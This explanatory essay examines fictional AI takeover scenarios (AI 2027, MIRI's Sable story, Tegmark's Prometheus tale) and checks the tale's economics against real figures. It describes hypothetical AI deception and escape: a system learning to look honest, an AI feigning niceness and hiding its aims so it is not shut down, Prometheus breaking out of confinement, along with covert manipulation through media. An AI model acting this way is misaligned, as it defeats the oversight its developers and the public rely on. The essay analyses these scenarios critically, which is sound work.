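# What fictional scenarios of AI takeover can and cannot show

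## What is an AI takeover story, and what is it for?

An AI takeover story is a narrative in which an AI system, or a group of people using one, gains control that nobody else can reverse. Such a story can be as short as two sentences. A company trains an AI system to do its research, but the system has aims the company didn't intend and designs a successor loyal to itself. The company and the government put that successor in charge of factories, weapons and power stations, and by the time anyone discovers its aims, nobody can switch it off.

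Writers on AI risk have published far longer versions, including one with dates, charts and footnotes. They disagree about what such a story can establish, partly because of imprecise wording.

Superintelligence means an AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In takeover stories, AI usually reaches this level through recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs a better version of itself and that version designs a still better one. A system is misaligned if its aims differ from those its developers intended. *AI 2027*, a fictional timeline from the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, describes one way a system could become misaligned. Training mostly rewards the system for succeeding at hard tasks, and the trainers can check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so it learns to succeed and to look honest.

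A scenario describes a sequence of future events, which its writer may or may not claim is likely. A forecast gives a date or a probability so that someone can score it later. A thought experiment uses an imagined case to test or support a claim, and the case can be as unrealistic as that purpose allows. Different readers can take the same text as a scenario, a forecast or a thought experiment.

Stories also differ in how much the losers know. In a covert takeover, the system's existence, power or aims stay hidden until resistance is too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects this kind. In its *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, a superintelligence gives nobody cause for concern until it is confident of winning. In an open handover, people and firms knowingly delegate to AI systems until control has passed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI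 sketch something close to this in *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI spreads gradually through the economy, people patch each problem as it comes up, and one ordinary day the systems become able to cut humanity out if they tried. *AI 2027* mixes the two, since its humans openly hand power to systems whose aims they have misread.

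### Who ends up in control

In the story that opens *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, people take over and an AI advises them. The Omega Team, a secretive group inside a company, owns the AI system, called Prometheus, and uses it to become, in effect, the world's government. According to *Prometheus Wired*, Impett's review of the book, Tegmark insists that Prometheus would escape the team's control sooner or later.

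*AI 2027* has one ending of each type. Its lead writer, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, described both on the podcast *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). In one, the developers patch over warning signs and end up with misaligned systems that nobody controls. In the other, they slow down and fix the fault, and the project's oversight committee of company executives and government officials, including the president, ends up in control. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that such a group would be too divided to impose a crushing dictatorship, though he still calls its rule "technofeudalism".

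Preventing takeover by an AI system can make takeover by its owners easier. A company that learns to make a superintelligence do exactly what its owners want has dealt with misalignment, but it has also built the tool an owner would need to seize power. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has written about this danger separately, and its *Sitemap* (2025) lists a post titled "How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world".

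### Three claims a writer can make with a story

The most modest claim a takeover story can support is that something could happen. One coherent example may be enough, because the opposing view is sweeping. If someone believes that governments would always have time to react to a superintelligence, a single sound example of a takeover too fast for them to react counts against that belief. MIRI uses scenarios in this way, to correct false assumptions. On its page, it refers to "proofs of concept" for classes of scenario and distinguishes these from predictions of the true chain of events.

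"Proof" is a strong word here, because a story can read smoothly and still describe something impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine. The example counts only if its steps agree with one another and with what people already know about computers, money, physics and institutions. Readers have to look outside the story to check the second condition.

A mechanism claim is stronger, because it holds that a particular route would work from given starting conditions. Each link in the route needs its own support from measurements, experiments or close precedents. The central link in *AI 2027* runs from automated coding to much faster AI research. Eli Lifland, another of its writers, defends it to Frazier and colleagues by dividing research into choosing experiments and coding them. He argues that some valuable experiments never happen because the code would take too long to write, and that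 an AI system that codes faster and more cheaply than the best human would make them practical. Researchers can test that argument by measuring how much faster a laboratory works with such help, and how soon a shortage of computing power holds it back. The story itself adds no evidence, because the faster research in it is a stipulation, something true in the story only because a writer said so.

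The step from intelligence to power is harder to establish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relies on it in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, quotes a reply from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without a comparable gain in power, so perhaps the machine will be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Whether much greater intelligence brings much greater power is a crux, meaning a premise that would change someone's conclusion if it were settled, and a story's plot can't settle it.

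A probability claim is a claim about how likely an outcome is. Supporting one requires estimating how many routes lead to takeover, how many lead elsewhere, and how likely each one is, and a single example provides none of this information. Past frequencies can help where they exist, and so can a model whose inputs other people can check.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten stories, or a hundred, would be more convincing than the one they wrote, because almost all pathways lead to the same ruin. But a hundred stories by people who expect ruin would mostly reflect what those people can imagine, and nobody could tell from them what share of the real pathways end badly. The case has to depend on a general argument about the endpoint. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, writing that the arguments in the first part of their book "ultimately carry the case". Bostrom similarly holds, in a passage that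 appears in Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), that one can draw conclusions about what a superintelligence would do "without knowing anything about the detailed means" it would adopt.

The dispute is over that general argument. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. A reader could find the whole story believable and still not know the answer to any of these questions.

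### From nuclear war to *AI 2027*

The word "scenario" is an old Hollywood term for the outline of a proposed film. According to Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024), the screenwriter Leo Rosten gave the term to his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank where he also worked. Millett (2014) recounts in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* that Herman Kahn and his associates at RAND turned scenarios into a planning tool in the 1950s by showing the US Air Force alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union.

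The British mathematician Good (1966) argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Most later plots build on this argument, which Tegmark dates to 1965. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* described a takeover in phases, in which an AI improves itself, prepares in secret and then acts openly. Tegmark turned the idea into a full narrative with human protagonists, published in the science magazine Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, added dates to the events. A newspaper column, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), described it as in essence rigorously researched science fiction. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in September 2025, and its middle part is about an AI called Sable.

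The role of prediction in scenarios changed between Kahn and *AI 2027*. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded, answers the charge that scenarios are out of touch with reality by saying that analysts do not use them to predict. It even advises analysts to look beyond the most probable course of events, since history keeps producing sequences that nobody would have believed. *AI 2027* states the opposite aim: "Our goal is predictive accuracy."

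Kahn's tradition also allowed for working backwards. Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* describes a method in which the analyst first picks a future to reach or avoid and then asks what could lead there, accepting implausible steps if they focus the discussion. A writer who starts from human extinction and looks for a way it could happen is using this method. The *AI 2027* team say they worked forwards, with no particular ending in mind. A story built to reach a chosen ending is poor evidence that events would lead there.

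### What the writers say they are doing

Writers give four main reasons for telling these stories. One is to make vague claims concrete. The *AI 2027* team complain that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", and their launch post, *Our first project*, says they wanted to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions such as doom or utopia. Kahn's institute had a similar reason. Analysts who stay abstract can avoid the details because no one set seems especially worth working through, so nobody examines any.

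Writing a concrete story also exposes gaps in the writer's own thinking. Kokotajlo has run exercises in which people spend a couple of hours writing out how they expect AI to develop. Some listed the advances they expected soon, then skipped ahead fifteen years to superintelligence, and on rereading could not say what would happen in between. Several moved their estimates earlier as a result. This is good evidence that the exercise changes minds, but it doesn't show that the new estimates are more accurate, since writers can also fail to imagine delays.

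Kokotajlo gives better examples in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun. While writing an earlier scenario, he realised that companies falling behind in an AI race would have a new motive to call for safety rules. During a war game for *AI 2027*, a player proposed using advanced AI to build lie detectors that work. Leaders could then question each other's officials about treaty breaches, and so agree to treaties that nobody could otherwise trust. In the game, a president could also test his own staff for loyalty, and the results led to a coup and a countercoup. The game produced a hypothesis with consequences for arms control that the team, by Kokotajlo's account, had not been thinking about at all, though it doesn't show that such lie detectors are coming.

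Writers also hope to provoke rival accounts. Two people with dated scenarios can find where their expectations diverge and later see who was right. Kokotajlo would especially like optimists at AI companies to write down how things go well, in at least a tenth of the detail of *AI 2027*. Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write such a story too, but add that optimistic stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. Tegmark ends the Nautilus excerpt by asking readers whether anything remotely like his tale could occur, whether they would want it to, and how they would write the ending.

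Writers also want to persuade. *Resources for Part II*, another page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that stories can compel "in ways that dry reason cannot". In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky says that at some point someone has to say what is happening and see how the world responds. Alexander hoped that *AI 2027* would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least get people to argue about specifics.

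### Truth-seeking and advocacy

Sun introduced the interview as a conversation about using scenarios for both truth-seeking and advocacy, and Kokotajlo's answers show how hard it is to do both in one text. He firmly distinguishes scenario forecasts from fiction. He says most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, and is dangerous to learn from because its writers are not trying to represent reality correctly. He describes *AI 2027* as his team's best guess, written with no lesson in mind.

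He then mentions that the team had Alexander rewrite it several times to make it more engaging. In Kokotajlo's account, this changed only the telling. But the telling includes emphasis, and the title emphasizes a year earlier than the team's median forecasts. Before publication, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late, had moved from 2027 to 2028. Other members of the team had even later medians. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and also, Alexander writes, "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating the result as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which is defensible to publish but quite different from what a reader would guess from the title. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website to clear up the misunderstanding.

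The Sable story fares worse by Kokotajlo's own test, because its writers say they wrote it to tie together arguments they had already made. They set it close to the present because that was easier to write. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they explain that they aimed for an "especially slow and comprehensible" course of events. Elsewhere they call the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic", because the real future will be full of odd details that no reader would accept. They may well be right, but this means they chose the features that make the story convincing for the reader's sake. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables and a story instead of clear premises and a testable case. It is fair to answer that the case rests on the book's arguments, but then the story is there to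 make the danger feel real, which is advocacy.

AI Futures Project described *AI 2027* as neither a recommendation nor an exhortation, but it has since taken up advocacy openly. Its later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, illustrates what it recommends to US policymakers. Putting the recommendations in a separate text is an improvement, provided that readers notice which kind of text they are reading.

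Sun asked Kokotajlo whether a detailed scenario creates an illusion of certainty. He agreed that the probability of events happening exactly as written is "extremely small", and said that part of the answer was to get more scenarios written, so that readers would see a branching tree of possible futures. This has proved difficult. *AI 2027* took about five people more than half a year of full-time work, and Sun told him that she found its research intimidating. The team's contest for alternative scenarios drew about fifteen entries, most of which Kokotajlo considered very low quality.

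## How does the secretly built system take over in Tegmark's tale?

Most of the tale that opens *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) follows a business plan. The Omega Team's company earns its money from narrow AI, meaning programs that each do one kind of task. The team is close to building the general AI that the chief executive wants, but hides this by encouraging colleagues to see its members as dreamers who are decades away. The members expect that a powerful government would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to stop them or steal their code. They go ahead because they think someone less idealistic will otherwise get there first. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, for much the same reason.

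The Omega Team has made Prometheus extraordinarily good at programming AI systems but left it far below human level at many other things, such as social skills. The team based this choice on I. J. Good's argument about the intelligence explosion. If Prometheus can keep improving its own design, it can later teach itself whatever else the team needs.

### From Friday morning to a million dollars a day

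The team launches Prometheus at 9 a.m. on a Friday, while their families think they are away on a company retreat. It runs in a locked room with no internet connection and learns from a stored copy of much of the web. At first it programs slightly worse than its makers, but it is so much faster that it does thousands of person-years of work in the time they take to drink a Red Bull. By 10 a.m. it has finished version 2.0, which is still below human level. Version 5.0 starts at 2 p.m. and astonishes the team. By nightfall they have version 10.0, which they put to work earning money.

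The team earns its first income on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, such as transcribing recordings or classifying images. Customers see only the result, so they can't tell that a machine did the work. Prometheus can handle about half of the task categories. For each one, it writes a separate program that does only that task, and the team runs copies on computers rented from Amazon's cloud division. The team earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on rent. To hide where the work comes from, the team has spent the preceding months opening thousands of worker accounts under invented names.

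Customers pay after about eight hours, and the team immediately spends the money on more computing, so its money doubles every eight hours and grows eightfold each day. Tegmark gives no starting sum, but at that rate $10,000 on Friday evening would become $320,000 by midday on Sunday, enough to earn nearly $1 million a day. Growth stops at about that level, because the team is running out of tasks and larger earnings would attract attention. This income is enough to fund the next venture, so the team never has to ask the company's chief financial officer for money and explain why.

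### Why the team makes films

The team looks for the product with the fastest return. It considers the stock market, but new rules on derivatives limit what it could earn there, and trading on inside information that Prometheus had hacked might draw attention. The team prefers computer games. It thinks Prometheus could design a hit in a day with $1 million of computing, and that the game could bring in $250 million within a week. That would double the team's money every day for eight days. With more games every day, the team expects to earn $10 billion before long.

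The team's cybersecurity specialist talks the others out of running programs written by Prometheus on ordinary online computers. Nobody knows how Prometheus's goals will change as it redesigns itself, so the team relies on confinement, keeping the system cut off from networks so that it can act only through its keepers. Prometheus can send only messages and documents, and only to a computer that the team controls. The team can't fully understand a program that Prometheus writes, so it can't rule out that the program, once online, would copy itself across the internet and give Prometheus a way out.

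The piecework programs are an exception because the team can confine each one to a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer. The team's virtual machine, Pandora's Box, imitates a computer with no screen, keyboard or network. A transcription program inside it receives one audio file and returns one text document. The box then erases its memory and reinstalls the program, so the program can't learn from one job to the next. A game can't run this way because it needs full access to the player's hardware, and a curious player might examine the code and find the box. The team therefore gives up games for now, along with the rest of the software market, worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

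The remaining products must be valuable, purely digital and easy for a person to understand. Films qualify because people watch them rather than run them as programs, and the team can watch them before release. This rule guards against code escaping, but it does much less to guard against content that influences people. The team can see everything that happens in a film without knowing why Prometheus included it. Later in the tale, the team gains power mainly through the influence of Prometheus's films, news and lessons on their audience.

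On Sunday morning Prometheus is still bad at making films. It takes about a minute to watch a two-hour film and read the reviews and any book the film is based on, and after a few hundred films it can predict quite well how audiences will respond. That night the team watches Prometheus's first film, an animated comedy in the spirit of Disney's *Frozen*, and some of them cry at the ending. Computing the images has used up most of the day's earnings from piecework. The team has chosen animation because realistic-looking actors would lead people to ask who they were.

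### From films to factories

The film website opens the following Friday with three series of three episodes each. The first episode of each series is free and the others cost 49 cents. Within a month, the site has dozens of series in all the major languages, with mouth movements and hand gestures that match the language. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three months. These figures need checking against what real audiences spend.

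A business of this size needs a cover story, so the company claims to buy most of its films from independent producers in low-income regions. These producers are shell companies in places such as Tiruchchirappalli in India and Yakutsk in Siberia, which few journalists will bother to visit. Their staff handle marketing and administration, and tell anyone who asks that the production team is somewhere else. The company also hires real screenwriters, who know nothing about Prometheus. Most employees can assume that people at another site do the bulk of the work. When outsiders begin to speculate about a powerful AI, the team spends a small part of its revenue on disinformation.

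The film money pays for more computers. Renting ever more cloud computing would look suspicious, so shell companies build data centres around the world to Prometheus's designs, using only standard parts. The team describes them to local people as "green data centers", since they run largely on solar power. The staff think they are managing an ordinary commercial cloud service.

The animated films also pay for research. Prometheus has found ways to build much better hardware, but the team won't let it control robotic factories, again for fear that it would escape. Instead, the team hires scientists and engineers at several sites and gives them reports that Prometheus wrote, pretending they come from colleagues at other sites. The engineers test the ideas and learn to build them. This goes much faster than normal research because Prometheus has already worked out the next steps. Prometheus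 starts with tools that people can quickly understand and use to make better tools. Within two years the team has far better computer hardware than anyone else, which it keeps secret and uses only to upgrade Prometheus.

The team sells other inventions through start-ups that look unconnected. A South Korean firm launches a battery that stores twice as much energy as a laptop battery in half the mass. A German firm announces a wire that is superconducting at room temperature, so it carries current without loss. Biotech companies in Boston and California run trials of drugs for weight loss and cancer. Over the following years, robots replace most workers in manufacturing, farming, transport and several other industries. Tegmark doesn't explain who writes the robots' software, although the team had earlier considered a game too dangerous to release.

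Lawyers hide the team's ownership of all these firms behind a series of intermediaries. The firms also build support before anyone might want to object. They spend much of their profit on community projects, often hiring people who lost their jobs to the new technology, and they donate generously to local politicians.

### News, slogans and a new world government

Within a year of the launch, the media company has opened news channels around the world. They are free, carry no advertisements and lose money by design, and the entertainment business covers the loss. In return, the team gains trust. It hires excellent reporters, who expose scandals, and it pays members of the public for tips. Many of the scoops it credits to citizen journalists really come from Prometheus, which monitors the internet in real time. Tegmark doesn't say how a system with no internet connection monitors it, though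 a one-way feed of data into the room would be enough.

In a politically divided country, the team runs a separate channel for each side under apparently different owners. Where governments censor the news, the channels obey the censors at first, and Prometheus advises the team on which politicians to present well, which to expose and which to bribe. Competing networks can't make a profit against a free service with more money behind it, so many sell their channels, usually to a buyer that later turns out to belong to the team.

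About two years after the launch, the team begins to use this trust to persuade people. The channels tone down old quarrels between nations and show sympathetic characters from the other side. They draw attention to the risk of nuclear war, and political support grows for reducing nuclear arsenals. The team also sells or gives away online courses that Prometheus tailors to each student. Some contain "persuasion sequences", in which each video shifts the viewer's opinion a little and makes them want to watch another. Much of this does good, which makes people less likely to suspect a plan behind it.

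The campaign settles on seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts in government social services, military spending cuts, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. They appeal to parts of both left and right, but the team's goal is to wear down every existing centre of power. Lower taxes, smaller budgets and open borders weaken states. Democracy helps because the team's media can influence who wins elections. Socially responsible companies, most of them owned by the team, take over services that governments used to provide.

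Many powerful people resist, but they can't agree on what to demand. Traditional industries compete for limited bailout money. The right finds that the team has adopted most of its slogans. The left dislikes the cuts in social services but welcomes the military cuts and the fall in poverty. Most voters tell pollsters that their lives are improving. Tegmark notes that the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4% of the world's income before Prometheus, so doubling their income and winning their gratitude would cost only about 4% of world income.

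Parties with the seven slogans win landslides in one country after another, and hardly anyone realises that Prometheus chose their candidates. The team's companies then combine their community projects in the Humanitarian Alliance, a nongovernmental organisation whose budget outgrows those of all governments combined. It recruits the people it supports to work for its cause, and many of them become more loyal to it than to their own government. National governments shrink until they have little left to do. Coups or mass uprisings remove the few dictators and others who refuse to be bought. A single power now runs the planet, and Tegmark stops the story by asking what the team plans to do with that power.

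### Who has taken over

Humans take over in this version, and they regard Prometheus as "the perfect oracle". It never disobeys, and Tegmark gives it no aims of its own. A handful of unelected people end up ruling the world on the advice of a system far more capable than they are. The chief executive picked them partly for their idealism, but the secrecy that protected them from governments also prevents anyone outside the team from holding them to those ideals.

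The team creates a world with less poverty and less war, though Mind Matters' *How AI could run the world* (2018) called it "a bureaucrat's idea of a vastly better place". Tegmark returns to the tale in chapter 4, whose section headings include "Totalitarianism" and "Prometheus Takes Over the World". According to the study guide SuperSummary, the team in this darker version uses Prometheus to set up a police state, and Tegmark also considers what would happen if Prometheus broke free. To explain why it might try, he asks the reader to imagine that a disease has killed everyone else over the age of five. An adult who had to take orders from small children might want to escape their control, even if the adult's aim was to help them.

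### How the tale compares with Bostrom's scenario

Bostrom's 2014 takeover scenario begins similarly. *Superintelligence 8* summarizes it as starting with researchers who build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly helpful in improving itself. The AI then takes over most of that work and sets off an intelligence explosion. Next it prepares covertly, making a long-term plan and pretending to be nice. Productivity Readers adds that it may hide its intentions from its programmers so that they don't shut it down. Once it is strong enough, it acts openly and may begin by killing the humans who could oppose it.

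The events of Friday in Tegmark's tale closely follow the first part of Bostrom's scenario. Tegmark then mixes the phases. Prometheus starts earning money while its abilities are still narrow, and the money pays for the computing that widens them. Bostrom's AI hides its plans from its programmers, but in Tegmark's tale the programmers and their AI hide from everyone else. The tale hardly has an open phase, since the public doesn't know who is behind the Alliance, even though it governs in plain view.

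Bostrom also lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control, each an ability that substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together. Tegmark's plot depends on five of them. Prometheus improves its own intelligence on the Friday, earns money from piecework and films, and within its first week writes a detailed plan for the team's growth. It then does technological research and influences the public through news and education. The sixth superpower is hacking, which the team considers for share trading but decides isn't worth the unwanted attention. As a result, the takeover needs almost no break-ins or weapons and happens mostly through markets and elections, with help from fake accounts, bribes and a few coups.

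### What Tegmark wanted from the tale, and how reviewers received the book

In Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, a podcast interview from Arizona State University, Tegmark said the tale was the first part of the book he wrote. He meant it for chapter 4, but his editor later suggested opening the book with it. Readers of the opening or the magazine excerpt meet this gentler version without the police state and escape versions that appear in chapter 4.

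Tegmark said he wrote the story because people are "so hung up about robots" and he wanted them to understand that intelligence gives enormous power even without a robotic body. The plot illustrates this well, because Prometheus stays in a closed room and acts through money and the engineers, lawyers and journalists hired with it. Impett writes that many AI researchers would question an earlier step, in which the machine learns about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter instead of by touching it. Language models have since learned a great deal from text, which weakens the objection but doesn't show that text is enough for everything Prometheus does.

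Tegmark left the ending open on purpose so that readers would take up his closing questions, and he wanted the whole book to start the same discussion. In *Life 3.0* (2017), an interview published by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit he leads, he said that people imagining the future tend to dwell on gloomy outcomes and need positive visions as well. He also asked whose goals a powerful AI should serve, and said that "tech nerds like myself" couldn't settle this alone. A story can start that discussion even if its events are unlikely, but his point about the power of intelligence is a claim about mechanism, so it depends on whether the steps in the story would work.

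Reviewers mostly liked the book. The science journalist Dan Falk, in Undark's *In 'Life 3.0,' Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, found it much more grounded than Tegmark's previous book, on multiple universes. He noted that *Science*, *Nature* and quite a few newspapers had reviewed it favourably. Rose (2017), in *When Machines Run Amok*, a review for the Wall Street Journal, called it "lucid and engaging" but pointed out that many computer scientists fiercely resist the idea of a superintelligence running amok. He also wrote that Tegmark's survey of a dozen or so futures later in the book seems "divorced from reality" because Tegmark neither refutes nor defends most of them. Neither Falk nor Rose discusses the Omega tale, so their praise is weak evidence that readers found its plot believable.

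The critics who discussed the plot were less kind. Impett calls it "Asimov-esque" and complains that Tegmark disregards the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence, while the economist Robin Hanson objects to the enormous lead the story gives a single team.

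## Do the tale's money and secrecy hold up against real figures?

Nobody has built anything like Prometheus, so most of Tegmark's tale is hard to check. The parts about money and secrecy are easier to check because the team earns its first fortunes in markets whose size people have measured, and it keeps a kind of secret that people have tried to keep before.

### The weekend's arithmetic

Money that doubles every eight hours grows by a factor of 2^(1/8), or about 1.09, each hour, so the 9% an hour given in Nautilus is right.

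A team with $18,000 on Friday evening would have $144,000 a day later and $1,152,000 by Sunday evening. The second day's profit is $1,008,000, which matches the tale's $1 million a day. The arithmetic for the rejected computer game is also correct, since eight doublings multiply the money by 256.

To make a profit of $1 million in a day, at two dollars of income for each dollar of computing, the team has to spend $1 million and take in $2 million. Customers would therefore have to post $2 million of work a day, all of it in the half of the task categories that Prometheus can handle.

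### How much work there was on Mechanical Turk

For *Analyzing the Amazon Mechanical Turk Marketplace*, Ipeirotis used a program that visited the site every hour from January 2009 and recorded every task on offer. By April 2010 it had found 6.7 million tasks from 9,436 customers, worth $529,259 in total. Tegmark's team would need almost four times that sum in a single day. On the median day, customers posted $1,040 of work and workers completed $1,155.

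Ipeirotis gives two reasons why these figures are too low. The program counted a task once even if the customer wanted ten people to do it, and it missed any task that appeared and disappeared between two visits. He claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude, but even ten times his median is only about $10,000 a day, or half a percent of what the team needs. The team also begins on a Friday night, which is a bad time because customers posted much less at weekends than on working days, and most on Tuesdays.

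The platform grew after 2010. *The Dynamics of Micro-Task Crowdsourcing* (Difallah, Catasta and colleagues, 2015) analysed five years of records from the same tracker. *Human Beyond the Machine* (Gadiraju, Demartini and colleagues, 2015) summarizes the results. The records cover about 130 million tasks between 2009 and 2014, with customers posting 10,000 new ones an hour and workers completing 7,500. The most common payment in 2014 was five cents. If every task had paid that, customers would have been offering about $12,000 a day. Some tasks paid much more, so the true figure was higher, but the average payment would have had to exceed $8 for the total to reach $2 million. In the earlier data, 90% of tasks paid less than ten cents.

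Other estimates are much higher. According to Inverse's *How Many Full Time Mechanical Turks Are There*, Ipeirotis later concluded that between $10 million and $150 million a year passed through the platform. A World Bank study, described in The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *World Bank sees huge opportunities in online outsourcing*, puts Mechanical Turk and its rival CrowdFlower at about $120 million a year combined. The top of Ipeirotis's range is $411,000 a day, and even at that level the team needs about five times as much work as the whole platform had.

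So growth would stop much earlier than in the tale. If the categories that Prometheus can handle made up half the money as well as half the list, it could take in at most about $205,000 a day, about $100,000 of it profit. A team that started with $18,000 would reach that limit within 24 hours. Tegmark saw there was a limit, but he put it at least ten times too high, and perhaps several hundred times.

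There weren't many customers, either. Pew Research Center cites an average of 1,278 active ones a day in 2015, so each would have to pay the team more than $1,500 a day. In Ipeirotis's data, the top 0.1% of customers accounted for over 30% of activity, and the largest, a transcription company called CastingWords, posted about $59,000 of work in sixteen months. A company like that would notice if a crowd of unfamiliar workers cleared its entire backlog overnight, though it might be pleased rather than suspicious.

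### Getting paid under invented names

The team also has to collect the money. Amazon's July 2026 rules would have made this difficult, though its 2017 rules may have been looser.

According to Amazon's *FAQs*, customers had up to 30 days to approve work, and new workers couldn't withdraw anything until ten days after submitting their first task. The team opened its accounts months in advance, but Prometheus couldn't do the work then, so somebody would have had to complete a task under each name to start the ten-day wait. After that, workers could transfer money at most once a day, or every three days if the transfers were automatic.

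Slower payment would be a smaller problem for the plan than the small market. If the team could reinvest only once a day, it would take about a week to go from $18,000 to a profit of $1 million a day. With a payout every three days, it would take a little over three weeks. The plan would take longer than a weekend but would still work, provided that there was enough to earn.

The invented workers are a bigger problem. Amazon's *Participation Agreement* allowed one account per person, banned workers from sharing a bank account and let Amazon demand proof of identity. It also banned using robots or scripts in place of human judgment. American workers had to supply a valid taxpayer number before starting. Amazon limited how many tasks a worker could do each day, partly to catch automated work.

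Tegmark gives the team "thousands" of accounts. If there are 5,000 and each task pays five cents, making $2 million a day takes 40 million tasks, or 8,000 per account. *Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* draws on records of 3.8 million tasks that 2,676 real workers submitted or returned between September 2014 and January 2017, or about 1,400 tasks each. Each of the team's invented workers would have to complete more than five times that many in one day.

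Amazon would also see both sides of the trade, because it would have the cloud bills, the worker accounts and the payment records. Tegmark jokes that Amazon never suspects such a bargain exists inside its own business, but it would take only one curious employee to compare those records. Amazon's cloud division took in about $17.5 billion in 2017, or $48 million a day, so a customer who went from almost nothing to $1 million a day over a weekend would account for about 2% of the division's sales.

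### What became of the platform

As in the tale, real customers often can't tell who did the work. In 2023, researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts. They used keystroke recordings and a program that detects machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026) reports the upper figure as if it applied to the whole platform, but it comes from one small job that suited language models unusually well. Still, those workers were doing roughly what the team in Tegmark's tale does, and ordinary customers don't have the keystroke recordings that the researchers relied on.

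The same study points to a weakness in the plan. The team's arbitrage is profitable only while nobody else has a machine that can do the work. Once language models became cheap, customers could use them directly and had less reason to pay people for simple tasks.

Nobody can try the plan now, because Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Mint quotes an organizer for data workers who said the platform had been in decline for years and many workers had moved to newer rivals.

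### Could the team earn its first million elsewhere?

The obvious fix is to have Prometheus do freelance work, where customers pay for whole jobs such as writing software, designing graphics or translating documents. The World Bank study put online freelancing at about $1.9 billion in 2013, over ten times the size of the market for tiny tasks. Hinrich Foundation (2019) gives $4.8 billion for all online outsourcing in 2016, or about $13 million a day. The team's $2 million a day would be about 15% of that, which is an enormous share for a newcomer but at least less than the total. A team that settled for $100,000 of profit a day would need only 1.5%.

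Freelance jobs are slower, however. A client reads proposals, looks at past work, may ask for a call, and pays when the job is finished, which may be weeks later. New accounts also have no reviews to show clients. Prometheus has narrow abilities on that first weekend and lacks the social skills that many of these jobs require. A more realistic version might have the team earn its first few million dollars over several months, and the plot could easily accommodate that delay.

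### A hundred million dollars a day from cartoons

The films have to earn over $100 million a day, or more than $36.5 billion a year. Netflix's revenue in 2017, ten years after it began streaming, was $11.7 billion, or $32 million a day.

Tegmark's figures are consistent here too. Growth at a constant percentage rate from $10 million a day after one month to $100 million a day after three gives about $32 million a day after two, which is when the team overtakes Netflix in the tale.

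The audience is harder to believe in. At 49 cents an episode, making $100 million a day would require selling about 204 million episodes daily. Most episodes last 45 minutes, so people would be watching about 153 million hours a day, not counting the free first episodes. Netflix said its members watched about 140 million hours a day in 2017. The team would have to exceed that within three months, mostly with animation.

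These viewers would also pay more per hour than Netflix subscribers, although Tegmark describes the site as cheaper than its competitors. At 49 cents for 45 minutes, they would pay about 65 cents an hour, while Netflix earned about 23 cents for each hour watched. A fan who watches every evening would be better off with a subscription. A common American card fee at the time, 2.9% plus 30 cents, would also take almost two-thirds of each 49-cent sale. The team could reduce that share by selling whole series or monthly passes, but that would push the price per hour down towards Netflix's.

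The sum is still possible. People spend far more than $36.5 billion a year on entertainment, and if every series were better than the best of Hollywood, many would switch. But they have limited free time, and however fast Prometheus makes films, people need time to hear about a new service, trust it with a card number and form a habit.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached this scale of revenue within months by selling AI. Press reports put its annualized revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025. In August 2026 Reuters, citing one anonymous source, reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That is a rise from about $25 million a day to $178 million a day in seven months. Annualized figures extrapolate a short recent period to a full year, so they overstate what a fast-growing company earned over the past year, and the Reuters source could be wrong. Even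 so, $100 million a day no longer looks absurd for a company with a valuable AI system.

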